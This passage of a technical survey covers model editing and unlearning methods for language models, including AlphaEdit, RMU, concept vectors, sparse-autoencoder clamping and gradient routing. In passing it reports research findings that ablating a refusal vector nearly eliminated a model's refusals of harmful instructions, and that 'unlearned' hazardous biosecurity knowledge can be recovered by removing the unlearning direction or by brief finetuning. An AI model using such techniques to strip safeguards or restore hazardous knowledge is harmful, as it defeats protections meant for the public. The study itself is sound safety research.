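MEMIT does less well when it makes edits one at a time. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME and MEMIT this way and found that scores on similar subjects fell steadily with both. MEMIT forgot just over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME.

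AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced, restricts the update to directions that the preserved keys do not use. These directions form the null space of the preserved keys. To find it, AlphaEdit collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀, computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, and keeps those with eigenvalues close to zero. From these it builds a projection matrix P with PK₀ ≈ 0. Any update of the form ΔP then leaves the outputs for the preserved keys almost unchanged, however large Δ is. The full update is

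$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

The columns of K_p are the keys of earlier edits, which the method is also meant to preserve. The identity matrix I comes from a regularization term that keeps the update small.

To see what the projection does, suppose that (0, 1) is the only key to preserve in the two-dimensional example. Then P = diag(1, 0), and the second column of any projected update is zero. Without the regularization term, the two updates become

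$$\Delta_{\text{write}} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta_{\text{erase}} = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both updates give the intended output for (1, 1) and leave the output for (0, 1) unchanged. But writing changes the output for the unprotected key (1, 0) by 2, compared with 1.6 under ROME. With the regularization term, each update would move the edited key's output only halfway to its target.

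The projection also limits which edits are possible. If the key to edit were (0, 1), P would turn it into zero and no update could change its output. Real keys rarely overlap completely with the preserved ones, but the more they overlap, the larger the update has to be. The protection is also approximate, because AlphaEdit treats any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero, and the protection covers only the knowledge that the 100,000 sampled facts represent.

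Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 CounterFact facts into the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in batches of 100. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edits and 94.2% of their paraphrases, while MEMIT succeeded on about 65% of each. Both methods disturbed many facts about similar subjects. The score on these facts was 89.5% before any editing, and it fell to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) have since repeated the experiment independently in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits, but the edited models often wrote incoherent text, which these scores do not measure. They could not tell whether the editing or the published code caused this. At 5,000 edits, the success rate fell to between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested, which is again the level of guessing.

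The later results are harder to interpret. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 97.8% and Llama 3 at 69.4%. If 5,000 edits had ruined a model, another 5,000 should not restore it, and Suresh and Hariharan say that GPT-J's recovery could be an evaluation error. Llama 3's score on the MMLU exam questions is firmer evidence of damage. It fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's architecture. On Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8% of edits succeeded, so editing feed-forward layers can change a Qwen model's answers even if attention holds more of its facts. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2, fewer than 50% of edits succeeded. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, which may distort the calculated change. The cause is less clear in Phi-3, which merges some of the matrices that other models keep separate.

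### Editing methods as unlearning methods

A model editing method can be used for unlearning by changing only its target output, to one such as "I don't know". Most of the techniques used in editing come from research on adding knowledge. For example, AlphaEdit's projection follows Adam-NSCL, a continual learning method from 2021.

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five editors with four unlearning methods. The editors were ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE. GRACE stores edits in a codebook of keys and values, and WISE stores them in a side memory made of additional weights, so both leave the original weights unchanged. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a penalty for drift on the retain set (KL), and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original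 answer.

They tested Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on two datasets. The first covered real-world facts that the models had learned in pretraining, and had 40 questions to forget. The second, PISTOL, covered invented contracts that the researchers first taught the models by finetuning, and had 20 questions to forget. The combined score below is 1, minus the overlap with the correct answers on the forget set, plus the overlap on the retain set. A perfect score is 2, and a model that forgets nothing or no longer answers anything scores about 1.

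| Method | Real facts, Llama-2 | Real facts, Mistral | Contracts, Llama-2 | Contracts, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| KL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| DPO | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| ROME | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| MEMIT | 0.99 | – | 1.00 | – |
| GRACE | 1.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
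| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that WISE and AlphaEdit outperform every unlearning baseline on pretrained knowledge. Their figures support this for Llama-2, where AlphaEdit cut the overlap on the forget set from about 0.82 to 0.08 and kept 0.69 on the retain set, while gradient difference cut it to 0.30 and kept 0.62. But gradient difference beat both editors on Mistral, and it beat them on the contracts with both models. Gradient difference has an advantage in these comparisons because it trains on the retain set and the editors don't.

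Among the methods that left Llama-2 usable, AlphaEdit was the most robust to rephrased questions. Rephrasing raised its overlap on the forget set from 0.08 to 0.14, compared with 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE and 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference. The model edited with AlphaEdit sometimes produced strange tokens instead of a refusal. Twenty human raters found the model's answers more trustworthy when the target was a refusal that the model itself had written to suit each question.

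ROME and MEMIT broke the models in the main test, leaving almost no correct answers on either set. The researchers found a simple fix called query merging, which joins several forget questions into one long prompt with a single refusal as its target. Merging the 80 forget questions in groups of five reduced the number of edits to 16. ROME then scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64 and slightly above gradient difference at 1.60.

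Query merging is one of the few techniques in this area that researchers designed for removal. It works because every question can get the same refusal, which makes removal easier. New facts usually need different answers, so the technique does not carry over to inserting them.

WISE leaves the original weights intact, so anyone who can bypass its side memory can recover the fact. AlphaEdit changes the original weights, but its changes were not selective in Boglioni and colleagues' test.

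### ZeroUnlearn: blocking the old output

An ordinary edit sets a new output for a key but doesn't rule out that part of the old output remains. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, add a requirement to prevent this. If the columns of K_f are the keys to forget, M_f their old outputs and M_n a neutral target, such as the output that makes the model end its answer, the method looks for a new matrix W′ that minimizes

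$$\lVert M_f^{\top}W'K_f\rVert^2 + \lVert W'K_f - M_n\rVert^2 + \lVert W'K_0 - M_0\rVert^2$$

The first term is zero when the new outputs are perpendicular to all the old ones. The second moves the new outputs to the neutral target, and the third preserves the outputs M₀ for other keys. ZeroUnlearn makes the first term exactly zero by setting W′ = PDW, where P removes every component along the old outputs. The other two terms and a regularization term then determine D.

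This projection acts on outputs, so ZeroUnlearn stops the layer from producing certain content for any input. AlphaEdit's projection acts on keys and protects chosen inputs from the edit. In the two-dimensional example, forgetting **k** would block the direction of its old output, (1, 1). The layer could then no longer output (0, 1) for the common key, and the closest it could get would be (−0.5, 0.5). A real layer has thousands of output dimensions, and 50 facts block at most 50 of them, so the damage is much smaller.

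But it grows with the number of facts, so Lin and colleagues use a different version, ZeroUnlearn-GD, for larger sets. ZeroUnlearn-GD adds a change to W, as the other editors do, and protects other keys with a projection like AlphaEdit's. It turns the requirement that new outputs be perpendicular to old ones into a penalty, which it reduces by gradient descent.

They tested it by removing 1,000 facts from Llama-3.2-3B. The figures below are percentages. For each dataset, the values in the first two columns should fall and those in the third should not.

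| Method | CounterFact: original answer | CounterFact: paraphrases | CounterFact: similar subjects | ZsRE: original answer | ZsRE: paraphrases | ZsRE: other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 29.6 |
| ROME | 21.9 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 33.7 | 33.1 | 29.6 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 28.0 |
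| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 25.3 | 25.2 | 25.3 |

Of these methods, ZeroUnlearn-GD removed the most but also did the most damage to other facts. On CounterFact, it left behind half as much as AlphaEdit on paraphrases, but the score for similar subjects fell by 40% from its starting level. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, it kept three-quarters of the original score. The added requirement therefore makes removal more thorough but more damaging to other facts, and it has no obvious use for inserting a fact that has no old output to block.

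### Adding and subtracting whole weight differences

Task arithmetic needs neither a key nor a chosen layer. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, finetune a model on a task and subtract the original weights θ₀ from the finetuned ones. The difference, τ, is a task vector. Adding it to the original model teaches the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse at the task:

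$$\theta_{\text{learn}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\tau,\qquad \theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_0 - \alpha\tau$$

The number α sets the strength. Unlike ROME and its successors, task arithmetic served both purposes from the start. To make a model less toxic, for instance, researchers can train a copy on toxic text and subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model.

If the finetuning consisted of one small training step, subtracting it would be the same as a step of gradient ascent. Over a longer run the two differ, because ordinary finetuning slows down as the model learns the examples, which limits the size of τ, whereas gradient ascent can keep changing the weights indefinitely. Neither method specifies a replacement answer.

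According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), adding several task vectors works best when they are nearly perpendicular and so do not interfere, and subtracting too much can damage general abilities. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) gives results for the original method on three image models and three text models. Models that combined several added vectors kept between 77% and 91% of the accuracy of separate models finetuned for each task. Subtracting a vector, while requiring the model to keep at least 95% of its performance on a control task, left accuracy on the unwanted task at 20% to 24% in the image models and 40% to 43% in the text models.

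Task vectors also suit continual learning. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) describes adding a vector for each new task and subtracting it to forget that task, though storing every vector takes a lot of space.

Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, used subtraction to help a model learn. They reasoned that an old answer might get in the way of a new one, and that removing it first would make room. Their method finetunes the model on the old facts, subtracts a multiple λ of the resulting difference, and then finetunes on the new facts:

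$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda\,\big[\mathrm{FT}(\theta,\text{old}) - \theta\big],\qquad \theta^{*} = \mathrm{FT}(\theta',\text{new})$$

In one example, the model first answered "Trinity College" when asked which university Watts Humphrey attended. After the subtraction it answered "The Wire", and after the final training it gave the new answer, "University of Michigan".

The table shows the percentage of new answers each model got right. For the third column, the researchers used LoRA to compute the difference they subtracted, then finetuned the full model on the new facts.

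| Model and dataset | Finetuning only | Subtract, then finetune | Subtract with LoRA, then finetune | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ZsRE | 81.0 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 66.0 | 69.5 | 78.7 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, ZsRE | 70.5 | 83.1 | 75.2 | 78.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, CounterFact | 32.1 | 56.4 | 32.4 | 56.9 |
| BLOOM-7B, ZsRE | 44.6 | 44.8 | 44.7 | – |

Subtracting first helped in every case, by 0.2 to 24 percentage points. It roughly doubled the editing time but usually left about as many unrelated answers unchanged as plain finetuning did. Ni and colleagues report that subtracting a full finetuning difference sometimes destroyed the model's core functions, so they tried the gentler LoRA version.

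This is direct evidence that an unlearning step can help a model learn new facts, but the setting was favourable. Before the experiment, the researchers trained each model on the old facts for three epochs to make sure it knew them. The subtraction may mostly have undone that recent training, and it could help less with facts from pretraining. A useful control would be to subtract the difference for unrelated facts. If that helped just as much, the benefit would not come from forgetting the old answers. The method also applies only to replacing facts, since a model that has never learned an answer has nothing to erase. Ni and colleagues warn that subtracting in that case may damage the model's normal knowledge.

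## Redirecting activations and switching off features

MEMIT and similar editors need a subject, a question and an answer for every fact. Nobody can list every fact in a whole field like virology this way, so some unlearning methods use ordinary documents instead. They set a target for the activations the model produces while processing those documents, then train the weights so that the activations match it.

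### RMU: a meaningless target for hazardous text

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is the method that Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark. It moves the model's activations on hazardous text to a random vector, which later layers can't use, and holds its activations on other text in place. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta(t)-\mathbf{h}_0(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

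Here **h**_θ(*t*) is the activation at token *t* in the model being trained, and **h**₀(*t*) is the activation in a frozen copy of the original. **u** is a random unit vector. The coefficient *c* sets the length of the target, and α sets the weight of the retain term.

Suppose a token's original activation is (3, 4), **u** = (0.8, 0.6) and *c* = 20. If the token is in a hazardous document, its target is *c***u** = (16, 12) and its loss starts at 13² + 8² = 233. If it is in a retain document, its target is the original activation and its loss starts at zero. RMU can satisfy both terms only if the trained layers can distinguish hazardous text from other text.

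Li and colleagues computed the loss at one layer ℓ and trained only the feed-forward weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, which saves memory. They set ℓ to 7 in Zephyr-7B and 15 in Yi-34B. They chose these layers by trial and error, starting from the third layer, so RMU does not localize knowledge in the way causal tracing does.

The length of the target matters more than its direction. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a "novice" in the subject. Further tests showed that it worked because it made the activations longer, and random vectors of the same length worked equally well. The right length varies widely between models. Li and colleagues set *c* to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for Yi-34B.

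The random direction has to stay fixed during training. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed direction with one redrawn at every step, using a variant that adds the random vector to the original activation. The fixed direction lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 26.5%, while the changing one lowered it only to 53.1%. A squared loss pulls the activation towards the average of its targets, and when the direction keeps changing, that average is the original activation.

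RMU lowered Yi-34B's biosecurity score from 75.3% to 30.7% and its MMLU score from 72.6% to 70.6%. Zephyr-7B's virology score dropped sharply to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. One reason is that the retain set was general Wikipedia text, so nothing in the loss protected harmless virology. Li and colleagues chose this text because RMU worked better when the retain set didn't resemble the hazardous material.

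### Variants of RMU

With a fixed *c*, the forget loss fails to converge if activations are already longer than the target. This is more likely in deeper layers, where activations tend to be longer. Adaptive RMU sets the target to β‖**h**₀‖**u**, so its length scales with that of the original activation. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) give this formula in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They also describe how a single word from the forget set can disrupt an unlearned model's answer to a harmless question, because training has tied such words to the random target. To make the model less sensitive to these words, they add a little random noise to the retain activations during training.

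The weight α also needs tuning for each model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) adjusts α during training and replaces the squared distances with cosines, so that only an activation's direction matters. It scores each model by multiplying the model's forgetting by its remaining MMLU accuracy, after correcting both for guessing. A score of zero here means MMLU accuracy has fallen to about the level of guessing.

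| Model | Before unlearning | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

RMU helped noticeably only on Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, but its failure on Llama may come from the settings. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) chose settings on a validation set, and their RMU run cut Llama-3.1-8B's biosecurity score from 68.3% to 34.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than two points.

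Atil and colleagues also tried an RMU-like loss on toxic language, but it reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. The direction that marks toxic text changes from layer to layer, so they found a separate direction for each of nine layers and trained the model's activations to be perpendicular to all of them. This reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%.

RMU also pushes every dimension of the activation, including those needed for harmless text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares average activations on the forget and retain sets to give each dimension an importance between 0 and 1. It sets the target for each dimension to *c* × importance × a random sign, so the dimensions most specific to the forget set move furthest. But a dimension with zero importance gets a target of zero instead of its old value, so the method still overwrites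 it on hazardous text.

With Wikipedia as the retain set, the feature-selective version improved only slightly on RMU, scoring 27.2% on WMDP (RMU scored 28.4%) and 57.1% on MMLU (RMU scored 56.9%). Chen and colleagues report a larger advantage when the retain set comes from the same field as the forget set. In that harder test, about 21% of individual words overlapped between the two sets in biology and 28% in cybersecurity.

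### Giving the target a meaning

If the direction hardly matters for forgetting, it can be chosen for another purpose. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the random vector with a concept vector, a direction in activation space that tracks one concept. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode many high-level concepts as single directions.

They find a concept vector with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations:

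1. Collect two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, such as questions with true answers and questions with false ones.
2. Run the original model on them and record the average activation at layer 7.
3. Train a logistic regression to tell the two sets apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector **w**.

They then train the model in one of two ways. Addition moves activations on the forget set along **w**, and ablation subtracts their component along **w**:

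$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}}=\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta-(\mathbf{h}_0+c\,\mathbf{w})\rVert^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta-\mathbf{h}_0\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablate}}=\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta-(\mathbf{h}_0-c\,(\mathbf{h}_0\cdot\mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w})\rVert^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta-\mathbf{h}_0\rVert^2$$

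If the original activation is (3, 4) and **w** = (1, 0), addition with *c* = 14, the value used for truthfulness in Zephyr-7B, sets the target at (17, 4). Ablation with *c* = 1 sets it at (0, 4), which removes the concept exactly. But the experiment used *c* = 50, which gives (−147, 4), so "ablation" here reverses the concept and makes it 49 times as strong.

The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B in percent. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. MC1 has one correct option per question and MC2 has several.

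| Training | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| Addition, random vector | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| Addition, truth vector | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 62.3 |
| Ablation, random vector | 50.2 | 57.7 | 38.6 | 55.6 |
| Ablation, truth vector | 32.9 | 52.0 | 26.1 | 40.0 |

Adding the truth vector removed nearly as much hazardous knowledge as adding a random one, and it made the model more truthful. Ablating a random vector did little because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so there is hardly any component to subtract. The truth vector also worked in ordinary RMU, which discards the original activation instead of shifting it as addition does, but it raised MC1 only to 39.5%.

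The forget loss applies only to hazardous documents, but the model's answers to everyday questions changed too. The shift in activations evidently spreads to prompts that resemble neither the forget set nor the Wikipedia text in the retain set. Shifting activations can therefore be harmful as well as useful. Ablating a refusal vector reduced the share of harmful instructions that Llama-3-8B refused from 98.1% to 1.9%, while adding the vector made the model refuse every harmless instruction in the test.

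Some of these shifts only bias the output. A vector for positive sentiment cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.5% to 43.9%. Even adding a random vector made Mistral-7B choose stereotyped answers 14 percentage points less often, more than half of the 24-point drop produced by the vector meant to reduce bias.

### A new capability or an old one?

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues also made vectors from instructions. The original model does poorly when the prompt is only a country's name followed by "Label:", but well when the cue is "Capital:". A probe that separates the two kinds of prompt gives a "capital" vector. For arithmetic word problems (the GSM8K benchmark), they compared bare questions with questions accompanied by either an instruction to think step by step or five worked examples placed before the question.

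The first three score columns in the table show results with the bare prompt. The last column shows the original model's score with the full instruction or examples.

| Model and task | Original | Random vector added | Matching vector added | Original, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, antonyms | 6.1 | 14.6 | 39.0 | 74.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, past tense | 1.8 | 1.6 | 27.2 | 83.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, capitals | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 91.5 |
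| Zephyr-7B, a person's language | 12.7 | 9.7 | 43.5 | 83.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, GSM8K, step by step | 15.8 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 18.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, GSM8K, five examples | 15.8 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K, step by step | 10.1 | 6.8 | 21.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K, five examples | 10.1 | 6.8 | 47.2 | 81.8 |

The matching vectors produced large gains, especially on capitals and in Qwen's arithmetic. But these results are much better evidence that the vectors bring out existing abilities than that they add new ones. In every row, the original model did better when told what to do. The capital vector is also the same for every country, so answers like "Tokyo" and "Lima" must come from the weights rather than the vector.

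The reasoning results fit this explanation. Adding the five-example vector raised Qwen's score by 37 points but Zephyr's by about one, and Zephyr is much weaker at arithmetic even with the examples in its prompt. The one exception to the general pattern was a harder set of word problems, on which Qwen scored 20.7% with the step-by-step vector and 11.4% with the step-by-step prompt. But the original model scored 59.4% on these problems with five examples in its prompt.

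Along with the gains, the vectors lowered scores on unrelated tasks, which the paper describes as unaffected. The past-tense vector lowered Zephyr's score on capitals from 24.6% to 2.1%. Adding the five-example vector lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 71.8% to 58.7% and left its WMDP score at 41.6%, well above guessing. For someone who only wants better performance, a good prompt works better and doesn't change the weights.

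The researchers also added the truth vector to the activations while the model ran, without training. This steering improved truthfulness too, but it didn't unlearn selectively, since WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. Steering moves the activations on every prompt, whereas training teaches the model to move them mainly on text like the forget set.

Most of the hazardous knowledge remains after unlearning. The researchers estimated the direction in which unlearning had moved the activations and then removed it. In the model trained with a random vector, this raised the biosecurity score from 26.8% to 62.8%, close to the original 63.9%. Finetuning on five examples from the forget set instead raised it to 59.0%. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues concede that their methods may only mask knowledge.

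### Switching off features with a sparse autoencoder

A probe needs labelled prompts for a concept someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a whole dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. It turns an activation **h** into a long list of feature activations **a**, then rebuilds **h** from them:

$$\mathbf{a}=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}=\lVert\hat{\mathbf{h}}-\mathbf{h}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1$$

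The function σ sets many features to zero, for instance by removing negative values. The first part of the loss rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalizes the total activation of the features, so that only a few are active at once. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognize, such as viral infection.

To unlearn a topic, researchers run the forget and retain sets through the model and look for features that respond much more strongly to the forget set. They then clamp those features, fixing their activations at a chosen value whenever the model runs. If a feature has activation 5 and direction **d**, clamping it to 0 subtracts 5**d** from the rebuilt activation, and clamping it to −20 subtracts 25**d**. This is the same as steering with a concept vector, except that the direction comes from the dictionary.

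Farrell and colleagues applied this method to hazardous knowledge in 2024, and some later work clamps features only under certain conditions. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU's weight changes are hard to interpret and that RMU needs gradients over both data sets, two drawbacks that clamping could avoid.

The dictionary affects how well clamping separates the forget set from the retain set. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) trained four small models on the invented authors from TOFU, then suppressed between 50 and 500 features for each author to be forgotten. They divided the rise in loss on the forget set by the rise on the retain set, so a ratio of 1 means that loss rose equally on both.

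| Model | About 4,000 features | About 16,000 features | About 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 |

Bigger dictionaries helped the two larger models most. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a bigger dictionary splits mixed features into separate ones, so fewer features respond to both sets. This is plausible, but the drop in overlap doesn't predict the size of the gain. Across all working features, the overlap between the two sets fell much further in Llama (from 0.94 to 0.33) than in GPT-2 Large (from 0.90 to 0.80), yet the ratio doubled in Llama and rose fivefold in GPT-2 Large.

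Even at a ratio of 6, the loss on the retained authors rose a sixth as much as the loss on the forgotten one. The ratio also doesn't show how much the model forgot, since tiny rises in both losses could produce the same figure. Results varied a lot between layers, with no pattern that held across models, so the experiment gives no general rule for where to place the autoencoder.

### Making the removal permanent

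Clamping happens outside the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the model can leave out the autoencoder and recover everything. CRISP uses the features to train the model instead. It works in two stages:

1. For each feature, count the tokens that activate it in the target documents and subtract the count for the retain documents. Keep the features with the largest differences, then discard any whose total activation on the target documents isn't high enough relative to the retain documents.
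2. Train LoRA matrices to lower these features' activations on the target documents. Two further loss terms keep the model's activations close to the original on the retain documents and on 20 generated sentences about related topics.

Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU on two models. "Related subjects" are ordinary biology or computer science questions from MMLU, which each model should still answer. An AI model gave text on or near the forgotten topic a fluency score from 0 to 2.

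| Model and topic | Method | WMDP | Related subjects | All of MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biosecurity | None | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, biosecurity | None | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | None | 41.0 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 1.27 |
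| | RMU | 33.7 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 0.68 |
| | CRISP | 29.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 1.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | None | 33.9 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 1.05 |
| | RMU | 28.7 | 36.0 | 44.8 | 0.64 |
| | CRISP | 27.3 | 38.0 | 46.3 | 0.81 |

CRISP's advantage is clearest in biosecurity. It removed about as much of the targeted knowledge as RMU and kept far more ordinary biology, as one would expect from a method that changes selected features instead of the whole activation. In cybersecurity on Llama, it removed more of the targeted knowledge than RMU but also more general knowledge. Its text was more fluent than RMU's in all four comparisons, though less fluent than the original model's.

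The paper ranks methods by a combined score, and CRISP beats RMU on it in every comparison. But for Gemma on cybersecurity, the unmodified model scores 52.6, higher than both CRISP (49.0) and RMU. The score gives forgetting so little weight that it can't show whether unlearning was worthwhile.

The word "permanent" may also overstate what CRISP does. CRISP trains the model to suppress certain features on hazardous documents but not on harmless ones. The model can still produce those features, so some of the knowledge behind them may remain in the weights.

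PISCES (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) acts on the weights more directly. According to Ashuach and colleagues, it uses a sparse autoencoder to break down the second matrix of a feed-forward layer and target hand-picked features. This is close to ablating value vectors, as Hong and colleagues did with ConceptVectors.

Other researchers use the features to guide training. Hatua and colleagues cite a 2025 method that limits weight updates to directions a sparse autoencoder has selected. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends the approach to robots. It finds features that recur when a robot's control model behaves unreliably and targets them for unlearning.

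RMU remains a common baseline. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, which uses projections instead of a random target, reports lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores on two models.

### Why a new fact is harder

Turning a feature up or down only works if the model already has that feature. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the model's own activations, and a probe can only separate activations that already differ. If a company was founded after a model's training ended, the model has no feature for it, and turning up "companies" or "technology" wouldn't add the name of the person who runs it. Hatua and colleagues had to finetune their models on the invented authors before they could suppress knowledge about them.

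Some new facts connect concepts the model already represents. "Lyon" and "Italy" probably both have usable directions, so someone could amplify the "Italy" direction whenever Lyon appears. But a fixed vector added on every prompt cannot express the connection between the two, which is the new fact. ROME stores such a connection by editing the weights so that the key for Lyon produces a new output.

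RMU's training setup could carry over to insertion more easily than its random target vector. MEMIT already sets a target for a middle layer in much the same way. RMU can use one random vector for a whole field of knowledge because almost any vector that is long enough will disrupt an answer, but inserting a fact requires a particular activation that leads to the right answer, and usually a different one for each fact.

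Existing features may be more useful for controlling what else a model learns during an insertion. Ashuach and colleagues mention CAFT, a method that uses sparse-autoencoder concepts to guide finetuning and prevent unintended generalization. The new knowledge still has to come from the training data.

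## Choosing the location of knowledge during training

The methods described so far start from a trained model and must work with its knowledge wherever ordinary training stored it. A developer who controls the training can instead reserve some weights for a topic before the model learns it. The main tool is gradient masking, which stops chosen data from updating chosen weights, so that the knowledge in that data is stored in other weights. Deleting the reserved weights later should remove the model's knowledge of the topic without having to search for it.

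### Gradient routing and absorption

In ordinary training, every example can update every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to restrict this. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged but multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. If a layer's output is **a**, and the mask **m** has a 0 or a 1 for each number in **a**, the layer passes on

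$$\mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{a}+(1-\mathbf{m})\odot\operatorname{stop}(\mathbf{a})$$

The stop operation keeps a number's value but blocks gradients from passing back through it. The two terms add up to **a**, so the prediction stays the same. Only entries with a mask of 1 send gradients back to the weights that produced them.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a single word, "California", while training a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever "California" was the next word, they applied a mask so that gradients from that position could pass only through the first number in the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", with "Sacramento" a little further down, although the researchers had not routed any of these other words.

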